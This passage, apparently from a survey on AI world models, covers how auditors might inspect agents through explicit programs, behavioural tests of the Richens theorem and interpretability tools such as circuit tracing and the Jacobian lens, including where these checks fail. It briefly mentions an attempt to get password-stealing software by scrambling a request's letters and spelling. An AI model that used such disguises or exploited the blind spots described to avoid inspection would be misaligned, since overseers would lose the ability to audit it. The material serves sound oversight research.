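Games with hidden information were harder. In Gin rummy, the program still got about a quarter of transitions wrong after 500 calls to Gemini, and Lehrach and colleagues attribute its success there to Gemini being a very weak player. When they withheld the hidden information from recordings of a bargaining game, the program passed every test on the recorded games but failed about a third of the same kind of test on new ones.

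Tests of this sort are also a poor check on an agent's beliefs. In games with hidden cards, the program must guess what the other player holds. The tests check whether each guess is possible given what the player has seen, but not whether the program makes each guess as often as it should. In the factory example, a program that guessed "faulty" after every alarm would pass, although the correct probability of "faulty" is 0.47.

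A program can also look right but behave wrongly. In the benchmark from *GameReplica* (2026), agents play an unknown web game and then rebuild it as code. Across six language models, the copies matched a game's appearance better than its mechanics. An inspector who watched such a copy run could easily trust it too much.

The name "code world model" can be confusing. *CWM* (2025) presents a language model trained on records of running programs, which predicts what code will do. What the model learned is stored in unlabelled parameters, so an inspector has no program to read.

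### Labels and breadth

| Agent | What people wrote | What the agent learned or a language model wrote | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | Object features, and the general form of motions and interactions | Object types, motions and effects of contact | None |
| BRAIN | Demand levels, service targets and actions | Not fully specified | Not fully specified |
| Gong and colleagues' model | The form of a rule | The rules, the world model and the names of intentions | Perception and world model |
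| Lehrach and colleagues' player | The game's rules in words, the program's format and the search algorithm | The program | Only in writing the program |

Variables that people define have a clear meaning but restrict what an agent can do. In AXIOM, "colour" means colour because the developers fixed which numbers hold it, which is why the colour repair worked. The same decision limits the agent to worlds made of coloured shapes. AXIOM learns its motions, so they suit each new game, but the learned components have numbers instead of names. A person has to observe what one does before labelling it "ball in free flight".

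The last column of the score table gives an idea of how much this flexibility lowers AXIOM's scores. For that column, the developers set by hand the distance at which objects start to affect each other. This raised AXIOM's average in nine of the ten games and put the agent ahead of both rivals in all ten. But the developers had to tune the distance for each game, which few people could do for a hospital or a city street.

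Programs ease this conflict because a language model can name many things in them, such as a variable for the discard pile, without anyone having to define the names first. But these names can be as wrong as those in a table, and the inspector has to test them in the same way. Adding realistic images reintroduces neural networks. In *Code World Model* (2026), a program keeps track of what happens in a virtual world while a learned video model draws it, so an inspector can read the events but not the process that produces the pictures.

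The IEEE's Spatial Web standard is relevant here only because it provides a shared vocabulary. If two agents and their inspector take the label "fault" from the same list, the label can have the same meaning for all three, but a shared label doesn't show that a learned variable with that label tracks faults.

### Comparison with deployed agents

The agents that companies now deploy to write software and operate computers are built on large language models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) suggests how these agents may manage without an explicit world model. The models' training text is full of actions and their consequences, so a network that learns to predict the text may also learn how the world responds to actions.

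The papers on AXIOM, BRAIN, the habit rules and the DeepMind game player report no tests on software or computer use. The web agent WebDreamer simulates the effects of its actions on a website before taking them, but *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that its simulator is itself a language model. Explicit-model agents are therefore difficult to judge by their scores. AXIOM beat networks that had no prior training, whereas a deployed agent starts with everything its language model learned in training.

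*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to play the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to discover each game's rules and goal. One version of the agent described its world model in text. A second also had to maintain the model as a program, a third was also told regularly to simplify that program, and a fourth also had tools and instructions for checking the program against every recorded observation. All four could run Python at any time, so the experiment tested the effect of having to maintain a program rather than of having access to code.

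Scores depend on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. With GPT-5.5 at the higher of two effort settings, the text version scored 72.5 and the plain program 69.7. Simplification raised the program's score to 73.1, and checking raised it to 74.8. The checked version scored highest in all four combinations of model and effort, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many resources as the text version. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text and checked versions both completed all 183 levels, scoring 96.0 and 98.8 respectively.

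Rodionov expected the program to matter more, so the result counts against his design. It rests on a single run per game, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out after the games were public, so the models may have seen the games in training. Even so, the result suggests that a strong coding agent loses little by keeping its world model in prose, and that the main reason to use a program is to make the agent easier to check.

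Rodionov's design only partly achieves that. He instructed Codex to use the program for planning, but nothing forced it to, and the controller didn't check how the program contributed to each move. The agent's files also included a tool that would stop a plan as soon as the game departed from the program's prediction, but no prompt mentioned it. The program could therefore be accurate and well labelled without affecting the move Codex made. In *Tycho* (2026), a separate agent writes the program and reports its findings to the agent that acts, but the acting agent is still a language model. Lehrach and colleagues' player avoids the problem because its search algorithm can use only its program.

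### Will legibility survive at scale?

Heins and colleagues hope that future versions of AXIOM will learn their basic assumptions from data, which would allow them to play games like Minecraft. Their model grows only as far as a game requires, then shrinks as it merges components. Merging also improves play in some games. Without it, AXIOM's score in Gold falls from 190 to 45. Supporters of programs can point to Rodionov's experiment, in which every version improved with a stronger language model and more reasoning.

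The opposing view is that making these agents more general also makes them harder to read. If AXIOM learned its basic assumptions instead of having them built in by hand, the numbers that represent position would no longer be labelled. Merging components reduces their number but doesn't label them. Gong and colleagues already needed a neural network to process complex scenes, and several of Da Costa and colleagues' methods for scaling up active inference hide the calculation. The parts of a program keep their names as it grows, but a long enough program is also hard to follow. Writing and revising one also takes a lot of resources, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes.

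For agents that learn from pixels or other raw data, the evidence favours the pessimists, since AXIOM has stayed legible only in a world of coloured shapes. Programs have better prospects because a language model with broad knowledge supplies the names used in them. But the evidence for them comes mostly from games with exact rules, and Rodionov cautions that he didn't test longer, noisier or real-world tasks. Both he and Lehrach and colleagues measured how well their agents played, but not whether people could find a mistake in the programs.

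## Can a model be recovered from an agent's behaviour?

Nobody wrote a world model for the language-model agents that companies now deploy, and an outside auditor may not have access to their parameters. The auditor can still give such an agent tasks and watch what it does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, this is enough to work out how the agent's environment behaves. If the agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, the auditor can use its choices to estimate the probability of each next state after each action, within a known margin of error.

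The theorem by Richens and colleagues recovers the environment's actual transition probabilities, while earlier theorems established less. The prior belief in the complete class theorem need not match the world. The good regulator theorem of 1970 is known for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but Richens and colleagues point out that any fixed rule for choosing actions counts as a model under that theorem, even one that picks the same action in every state.

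### The assumptions

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent must see the current state, be able to reach any state from any other, and always make the same choice in the same circumstances.

The auditor sets the goals. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. The auditor can string simple goals into a sequence and allow several sequences as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a set series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Because the auditor chooses the goals, the method avoids the problem that an agent's choices alone cannot determine both its beliefs and its preferences.

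The agent also has to be competent. For every goal up to some depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent, where *δ* is called the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 45% of the time. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or was trained.

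If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the auditor's estimate, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

### Reading a probability from the agent's bets

Suppose a machine breaks down in 20% of runs and workers repair it each time. An auditor who doesn't know this figure wants to learn it from the agent, so they set a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then run the machine 25 times with at most *k* breakdowns, or press a red button and then run it 25 times with more than *k*. The agent cannot do both, so its first press shows which one it is more likely to achieve. The auditor repeats the test with different values of *k*.

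| *k* | Chance of at most *k* breakdowns | Chance of more than *k* | Button a perfect agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.77 | Red |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Red |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.22 | Green |

The agent switches to green at *k* = 5, which gives 5/25 = 0.2, the true probability. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would switch at the same point, because pressing green at *k* = 4 would give it less than nine tenths of the best available chance. When the two chances are closer together, such an agent may switch early or late, so a higher failure rate widens the margin of error. The auditor needs to see only the first press and can stop the agent before it runs any machines.

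Each run adds two sub-goals, one for starting the machine and one for the outcome, so 25 runs and a button press make a goal of depth 51. With a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error is then about 0.105 for a true probability of 0.5. For a true probability of 0.01, it is about 0.021, which is twice the probability itself.

This test would miss the rarer event. If the machine breaks down once in 100 runs, the chance of no breakdowns in 25 runs is 0.78, so a perfect agent presses green even at *k* = 0 and the auditor's estimate is zero. The agent would do the same for any breakdown rate below 0.027, so the test cannot check the factory owner's limit of one breakdown per hundred cycles. Distinguishing a breakdown rate of one in 100 from zero takes at least 69 runs and a depth of 139. For an event with a probability of one in a million, it takes about 693,000 runs and a depth of 1.4 million.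 Serious accidents are often rare, so the method's estimates of their probabilities have the largest relative errors.

Longer goals can make up for a less competent agent. A failure rate of 0.9 at depth 451 gives the same bound as a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 51. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only immediate outcomes reveals nothing about the size of any single probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, not how good it is. If it runs machine A instead of machine B to get product at the next step, the auditor learns that A is at least as likely as B to yield product, but not whether the machines succeed nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

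### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
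|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked fairly well for experienced agents because their average failure rate was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that assumes only a low average failure rate.

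Most of the error that remained at great depth probably came from the agents rather than the method, which seems to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent with 10,000 steps of experience has tried each about 100 times. Its own estimate of a 0.2 probability would typically be off by about 0.03, which is almost exactly the remaining error. For an agent with 500 steps, the same calculation gives about 0.14.

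However, these agents planned with an explicit world model that was hidden from the method. The experiment shows that the method can recover such a model from an agent that plans with it consistently, but does not show that the method would work on a large learned model.

### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

Language-model agents often choose at random among likely actions and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions.

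Randomness makes the estimates less precise. At depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.1, the new error bound is 0.19 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.087 for a probability of 0.01. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always have at least half the best chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. An auditor who sees only the agent's choices has to repeat each offer to learn which button the agent presses more often.

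The extension to hidden states is of limited use because the goals still refer to the true states, even if the agent can't tell which state it is in. Cifuentes shows that after the first press, an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random until it has made enough attempts, since there is no time limit. It may achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result fails. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, the best agent needs no transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

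A third improvement simplifies the goals. In the original proof, "at most five breakdowns in 25 runs" stands for a list of every order of outcomes it permits, and the two options together cover about 34 million orders. Cifuentes needs only two sequences per goal, such as "one breakdown" or "seven clean runs in a row". If the breakdown rate is 0.2, a perfect agent prefers seven clean runs (probability 0.21) to one breakdown (0.20), and one breakdown to eight clean runs (0.17). Those two choices show that the rate is between 0.188 and 0.204, using goals no deeper than 17.

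### What an auditor learns

A recovered model shows what an agent's choices imply about the world, but not whether the agent used such a model to make them. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would pass the same test. The recovered model also doesn't show the agent's own goals, because the auditor supplied the goals for the test and the agent may pursue others once deployed.

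The recovered probabilities also aren't enough to answer some questions people ask after an accident. Suppose half of all machines break if the agent runs them fast, and half break if it runs them slowly. The same machines might break at both speeds, or each speed might break a different half. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. But if a machine breaks at high speed, running it slowly would have saved it only in the second case. *What Capable Agents Must Know* explains that recovering such counterfactuals requires further assumptions about how chance affects the outcomes of different actions.

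Richens and colleagues think their method could support safety proposals such as that of Dalrymple and colleagues, which need an accurate world model. Capable agents may work in environments that people don't know how to model, and an auditor could then extract the model from the agent. But a verifier that checks an agent against the agent's own model will miss any mistake that the agent and the model share. If the agent acts as if a rare accident never happens, the extracted model will also rule it out, and the verifier will approve plans that risk it.

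### Could this work on a language-model agent?

The most obvious obstacle is the number of questions required. With 25 runs per goal, an auditor who keeps halving the range of possible switching points needs about five questions for each transition. The 20-state environment has 2,000 transitions, so recovering all of them takes about 10,000 questions. The factory with twenty yes-or-no facts and two actions would take about 11 trillion questions, or about 350 years at a thousand questions a second. An agent working on a real computer faces far more states. Recovering a complete model at that scale is therefore infeasible, but an auditor who cares about one transition needs only about five questions, or several times as many if the agent chooses at random.

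Many reinforcement learning agents compute a Q-value for each action, which estimates the reward to expect from it. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which the Q-values for a sufficient set of goals determine a single world model. Language-model agents do not normally supply these values.

An auditor can write any goal into a prompt, but getting the agent to pursue it is harder than asking enough questions. If its developers have trained it never to aim for damage, the agent might press green at every *k*, even when the machine breaks down in 20% of runs and the chance of no breakdowns in 25 runs is 0.004. The auditor would then estimate the breakdown rate as zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent's failure rate when it aims for no breakdowns is over 0.99, but the auditor can't tell that from the button the agent presses.

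Checking the failure rate separately is circular, because the auditor would have to know how well the best possible agent would do, and that depends on the probabilities the auditor is trying to find. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent falls too far short of the best possible agent on some set of goals, there is a different world model under which the same behaviour would count as competent. An auditor can't tell from the choices alone whether an agent is planning badly or planning well with false beliefs.

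The auditor can avoid part of this problem by testing the agent in a simulation whose probabilities are known. The auditor can then use the recovered numbers to check whether the agent's choices fit that simulation, but not whether they would fit the real world.

The assumption that the agent can always return to any earlier state also excludes many accidents that auditors worry about. An agent can run a repairable machine 25 times, but it can't restore a file after deleting the only copy, or take back a leaked password. A simulation can undo such events with a reset, but the agent would have to treat each reset as an ordinary part of its world.

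### Networks that predict well without a coherent map

Before trying to recover a world model, an auditor might want to know whether the agent has a consistent one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops tests for this and applies them to networks trained on directions for journeys between points in Manhattan. The true world model is a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Given a start and a destination, each network had to produce a series of turns. For new journeys, 97% of the routes produced by the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

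Predicting a legal next step can be a very weak test of whether a network tracks the current position. In a variant of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore use two tests that examine longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Their distinction test checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal from one position but not from another.

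They also tested the networks with detours, randomly replacing some of a network's choices with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. The last column below gives the share of journeys that remained valid when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid journeys with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
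| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors by the network do not explain these faults.

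The same tests on language models used puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 for compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different verdicts on the same new clue. The paper says that no model scored above 0.40 for compression, but its own table lists 0.53 for one version of Qwen 1.5. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

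The results also depend on a threshold, because the researchers count a continuation as allowed only if the network gives every step a probability above 0.01. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as too sensitive and instead tests networks on adversarial sequences, which are chosen to expose errors.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned the law of gravity. They trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of orbits, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Across five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all wrong. In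 three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the planets' true masses, velocities and positions led to the correct law every time.

This is good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law to the new task. It is weaker evidence that the network had no usable knowledge of the law, because the extra training may have failed to draw on knowledge the network already had.

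An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn just enough to do their original task. Vafa and colleagues took a network that predicted moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right, and tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same moves.

### Why both findings can be true

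These results don't contradict the theorem, which applies only to agents that are competent at a wide range of goals. The theorem doesn't cover the network trained on shortest routes, which was competent at one kind of journey but failed when detours changed the task slightly. The random-walk network handled detours far better and also distinguished positions almost perfectly. This fits the idea that broader competence requires a better model, though three networks are too few to establish it.

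The two lines of research also examine different abilities. In the original theorem, the agent sees the current state, and the auditor recovers what happens next. In the taxi tests, the network has to work out its location from a list of turns, and its errors arise in that step. The extension to hidden states doesn't cover this ability, because an agent that moves at random doesn't need to track its location. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses it by examining what an agent's memory must contain if the agent sees only its own history and isn't told which task or environment it faces.

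An auditor therefore has to test how far a deployed language-model agent meets the theorem's conditions. One way is to combine the two methods by bringing the agent to the same state through different histories and offering it the same bets each time. Suppose its choices imply a breakdown rate of 0.2 after one history and 0.02 after another, and the difference exceeds the margin of error. Then no single world model accounts for its choices, and the auditor should not use either rate to explain them.

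## Can a model be read from inside a large network?

An auditor who has an agent's parameters can look for a world model inside its network as well as in its choices. In the 1990s, researchers were already sorting the internal activity of recurrent networks into states and describing each network's decisions as a finite-state automaton, a list of states and transitions that a person can read (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

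Current methods recover less from large networks than the factory agent's tables provide. To match those tables, they would have to supply labelled beliefs, predictions about the effects of actions, and preferences, and show that the network computed its decision from them. So far they can find a belief whose correct value researchers already know, trace part of how a network produced one word, or list words that its current activity makes it more likely to write.

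### Small networks trained on a known process

The task is easiest when researchers have designed the process that generates a network's training data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where in the pattern the process is, and Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

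| Symbols seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The odds for the next symbol are even in every row, but the odds for the symbol after it are not. An observer who kept only the odds for the next symbol would predict later ones badly. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a network trained only to predict the next symbol to keep track of the full belief.

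They tested this on transformers, the kind of network behind language models. For each symbol it reads, a transformer maintains a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and recorded its residual stream, 64 numbers at each position, for every possible input. Because they knew the process, they could also calculate what an ideal observer would believe after each input. They then used linear regression to find the weights *W* and constants *c* that best satisfied

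belief ≈ *W* × activity + *c*.

The ideal beliefs for this process form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression recovered the same fractal from the network's activity, and it still worked when the researchers fitted it to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed towards the centre of the triangle, so the regression was not just forcing the data into the expected shape.

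A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about this process, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between the next-symbol odds (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need for its next prediction. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

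This result depends on knowing the process beforehand. The regression needs the correct beliefs as its targets, and whoever designed the process supplies labels such as "next is the random bit". Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent the smallest of them, but an auditor with only the network would not know which model that was. Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary language, and beliefs about its state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could represent them only in compressed form.

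A failed search would prove little either, because a hand-built transformer solves the two-bit task without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks update beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. They found the network's equivalent of the factory agent's 0.47, but not the tables or the arithmetic behind it.

### The same test on language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on six open language models without training them further. Each language model read 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. After reading enough of a sequence, the language models predicted it well, and linear regression recovered the ideal beliefs from their activity with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

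The researchers also replaced the part of a model's activity that encoded its belief over the last ten letters with the encoding of a different belief, and the model's prediction shifted to the one the new belief implied. Inserting an unrelated random belief did not produce that shift. An inspector would want to carry out the same intervention on the factory agent, and it worked on models with billions of parameters.

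However, the high R² values overstate the result. For three of the four example processes, the regression still recovered much of the supposed belief when the letters were independent random draws, with no hidden pattern to track. The models typically predicted only about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. It is also unclear whether the parts of the belief that don't affect the next letter influence later predictions. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not extend to others.

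Text that resembles ordinary writing is a harder test. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers steered a language model as it wrote so that a hidden variable they had chosen ran through the text. A transformer learned the expected belief pattern, but it was not the dominant pattern in the network's activity. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the variable. An auditor who examined only the strongest patterns would probably have missed it.

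*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that act and exchange information, and defines an agent's belief by its history of both actions and observations. This brings the theory closer to describing the maze and factory agents, but an auditor would still need to know which hidden states to test for.

### From activity to a graph

Anthropic's interpretability researchers developed a method that does not require a known process. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain a single word of a language model's output by breaking the computation into readable parts. Individual neurons are poor candidates for those parts because each often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore learn new parts, called features, in a process with six steps:

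1. **Learn the features.** Each layer of a transformer has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and usually a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. The researchers train a second network to imitate the MLPs using millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. If *y* is an MLP's output and *ŷ* is the imitation, training minimises the sum of ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.
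2. **Build a replacement model.** This is a copy of the language model in which the features take the place of the MLPs. It keeps the original attention components.
3. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers run the original model on the prompt, add whatever the features got wrong as error terms, and fix the attention patterns at their original values.
4. **Draw an attribution graph.** Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible next words. The strength of a connection is the activity of its source multiplied by a weight, so a feature with activity 2 and weight 0.5 adds 1 to its target. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections.
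5. **Prune and label.** The researchers delete nodes with little influence on the output, read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, name it, and group similar features together.
6. **Test the graph.** They suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

The researchers used this method to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, adds 36 and 59. The graph showed one path working out that a 6 and a 9 give a final 5, while other paths estimated the size of the sum. Together they produced 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is consistent with the graph because the tens digit is right and only the final digit is wrong. The 8 is also the final digit of 9 plus 9, but suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91, whereas 6 plus 6 would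 end in 2. The graph correctly separated the paths but did not fully predict what would happen when one of them failed.

### How much the graph leaves out

After step 3, the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original model because the error terms guarantee it, so the match is no evidence that the features explain the output. The uncorrected replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues limited the test to words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

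With 10 million features, the imitation of the research model's MLPs had an average error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features. These errors can build up from layer to layer. In one example graph for the research model, 61% of the influence on the output came from words in the prompt and 39% from error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation.

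Pruning makes the graphs easier to read but discards more of the explanation. It typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The replacement may also work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected copy and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over subsequent layers. In another test, the graphs' rankings of how strongly one feature affected another correlated reasonably well (0.72) with the measured effects.

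None of these figures measures how often a graph gives its reader a usable explanation. Ameisen and colleagues report "many cases" in which the graphs were "essentially useless" because the method does not explain why attention moves information from one place to another. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered B because the model had marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

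In another example, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software by scrambling the capital letters and spelling. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, since attacks often use unusual inputs.

Outside researchers can now make such graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is a software library for finding, labelling and testing them, and its developers have tried it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

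### Words a model is disposed to write

The Jacobian lens, a newer method from Anthropic, gives an auditor a quicker view of what a model is working with at a given moment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the method, and Anthropic announced the work in July in *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

The researchers measure how a small change in a layer's activity would alter the final layer's activity, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 ordinary prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

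*J* = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer).

The method multiplies the model's activity on a new prompt by *J*, then applies the model's usual conversion from final activity to word scores. This gives a ranked list of words that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. Because *J* averages over many contexts, the list can include words that the model never writes in the current one.

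Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction in the model's activity that stands for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 as the computation moved through the layers of Opus 4.5.

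The lens has two advantages for an auditor. Unlike the regression for beliefs, it doesn't require choosing a variable to look for in advance. Its labels also come from a fixed calculation on the model's vocabulary, whereas a person has to name the features in an attribution graph.

A word in the lens still may not have influenced the model's answer. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with various questions or tasks, and exchanged the directions for "Spanish" and "French":

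| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight such passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every kind of task. But the swap affected only answers to questions that required the model to name the language or reason from it. An auditor who saw "Spanish" in the lens while the model continued the passage could easily make the mistake of concluding that the word was guiding the continuation.

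Information can also guide a model without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length of a line. The lens captures a small part of the activity, with about 25 words active at once and never more than 10% of the total variation. Disabling the strongest of these words reduced performance on multi-step questions to almost nothing but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. If an agent's routine actions work in the same way, the lens could miss the reasons for them.

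Even when the lens shows the right word, it gives less information than a probability table. A high score for "spider" means the activity makes the model more likely to output that word, not that the model assigns some probability to the animal being a spider. If "fault" were at the top of a factory agent's list, the owner couldn't tell from that whether the agent represented a fault as likely, unlikely or already repaired. The basic lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

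### Several circuits, one behaviour

Many of these methods look for a circuit, a set of connected parts in a network that together produce some behaviour. Even with full access to the network, researchers may find more than one circuit that fits the same behaviour.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits for the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed the swap tests of causal abstraction. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on might compute "either but not both", or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". If both accounts pass the tests on a network with a handful of neurons, an auditor of a large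 model has no reason to assume that the first account to pass is the only one.

According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), different methods of circuit analysis can find different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model. Methods that start from a proposed algorithm also cannot discover one that nobody has proposed.

Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour is computationally hard in general, which makes it difficult for an auditor to choose between rival circuits by size. One of the pruned graphs that Ameisen and colleagues describe has 55 nodes, which gives about 36 quadrillion possible subsets. Checking whether one subset reproduces a behaviour on a list of test inputs is easy, but showing that no smaller subset does is much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham,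 2025) analyses this problem. It is cited by *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks for automated methods with provable guarantees. Practical methods use shortcuts, so the circuit they return may include unnecessary parts or be larger than another that reproduces the same behaviour.

### From one prompt to the next

An explanation of one answer may not apply to a similar question. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different versions of the same task could share few connections, and that a circuit for one version could poorly explain the model's behaviour on another. The paper proposes grouping examples that the model seems to process in similar ways, then looking for a circuit in each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses, because examples that the method groups together may still involve different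 mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with individual features. They wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A graph for one prompt might contain a feature labelled "say 'during'", but that feature would be missing on some of the other prompts.

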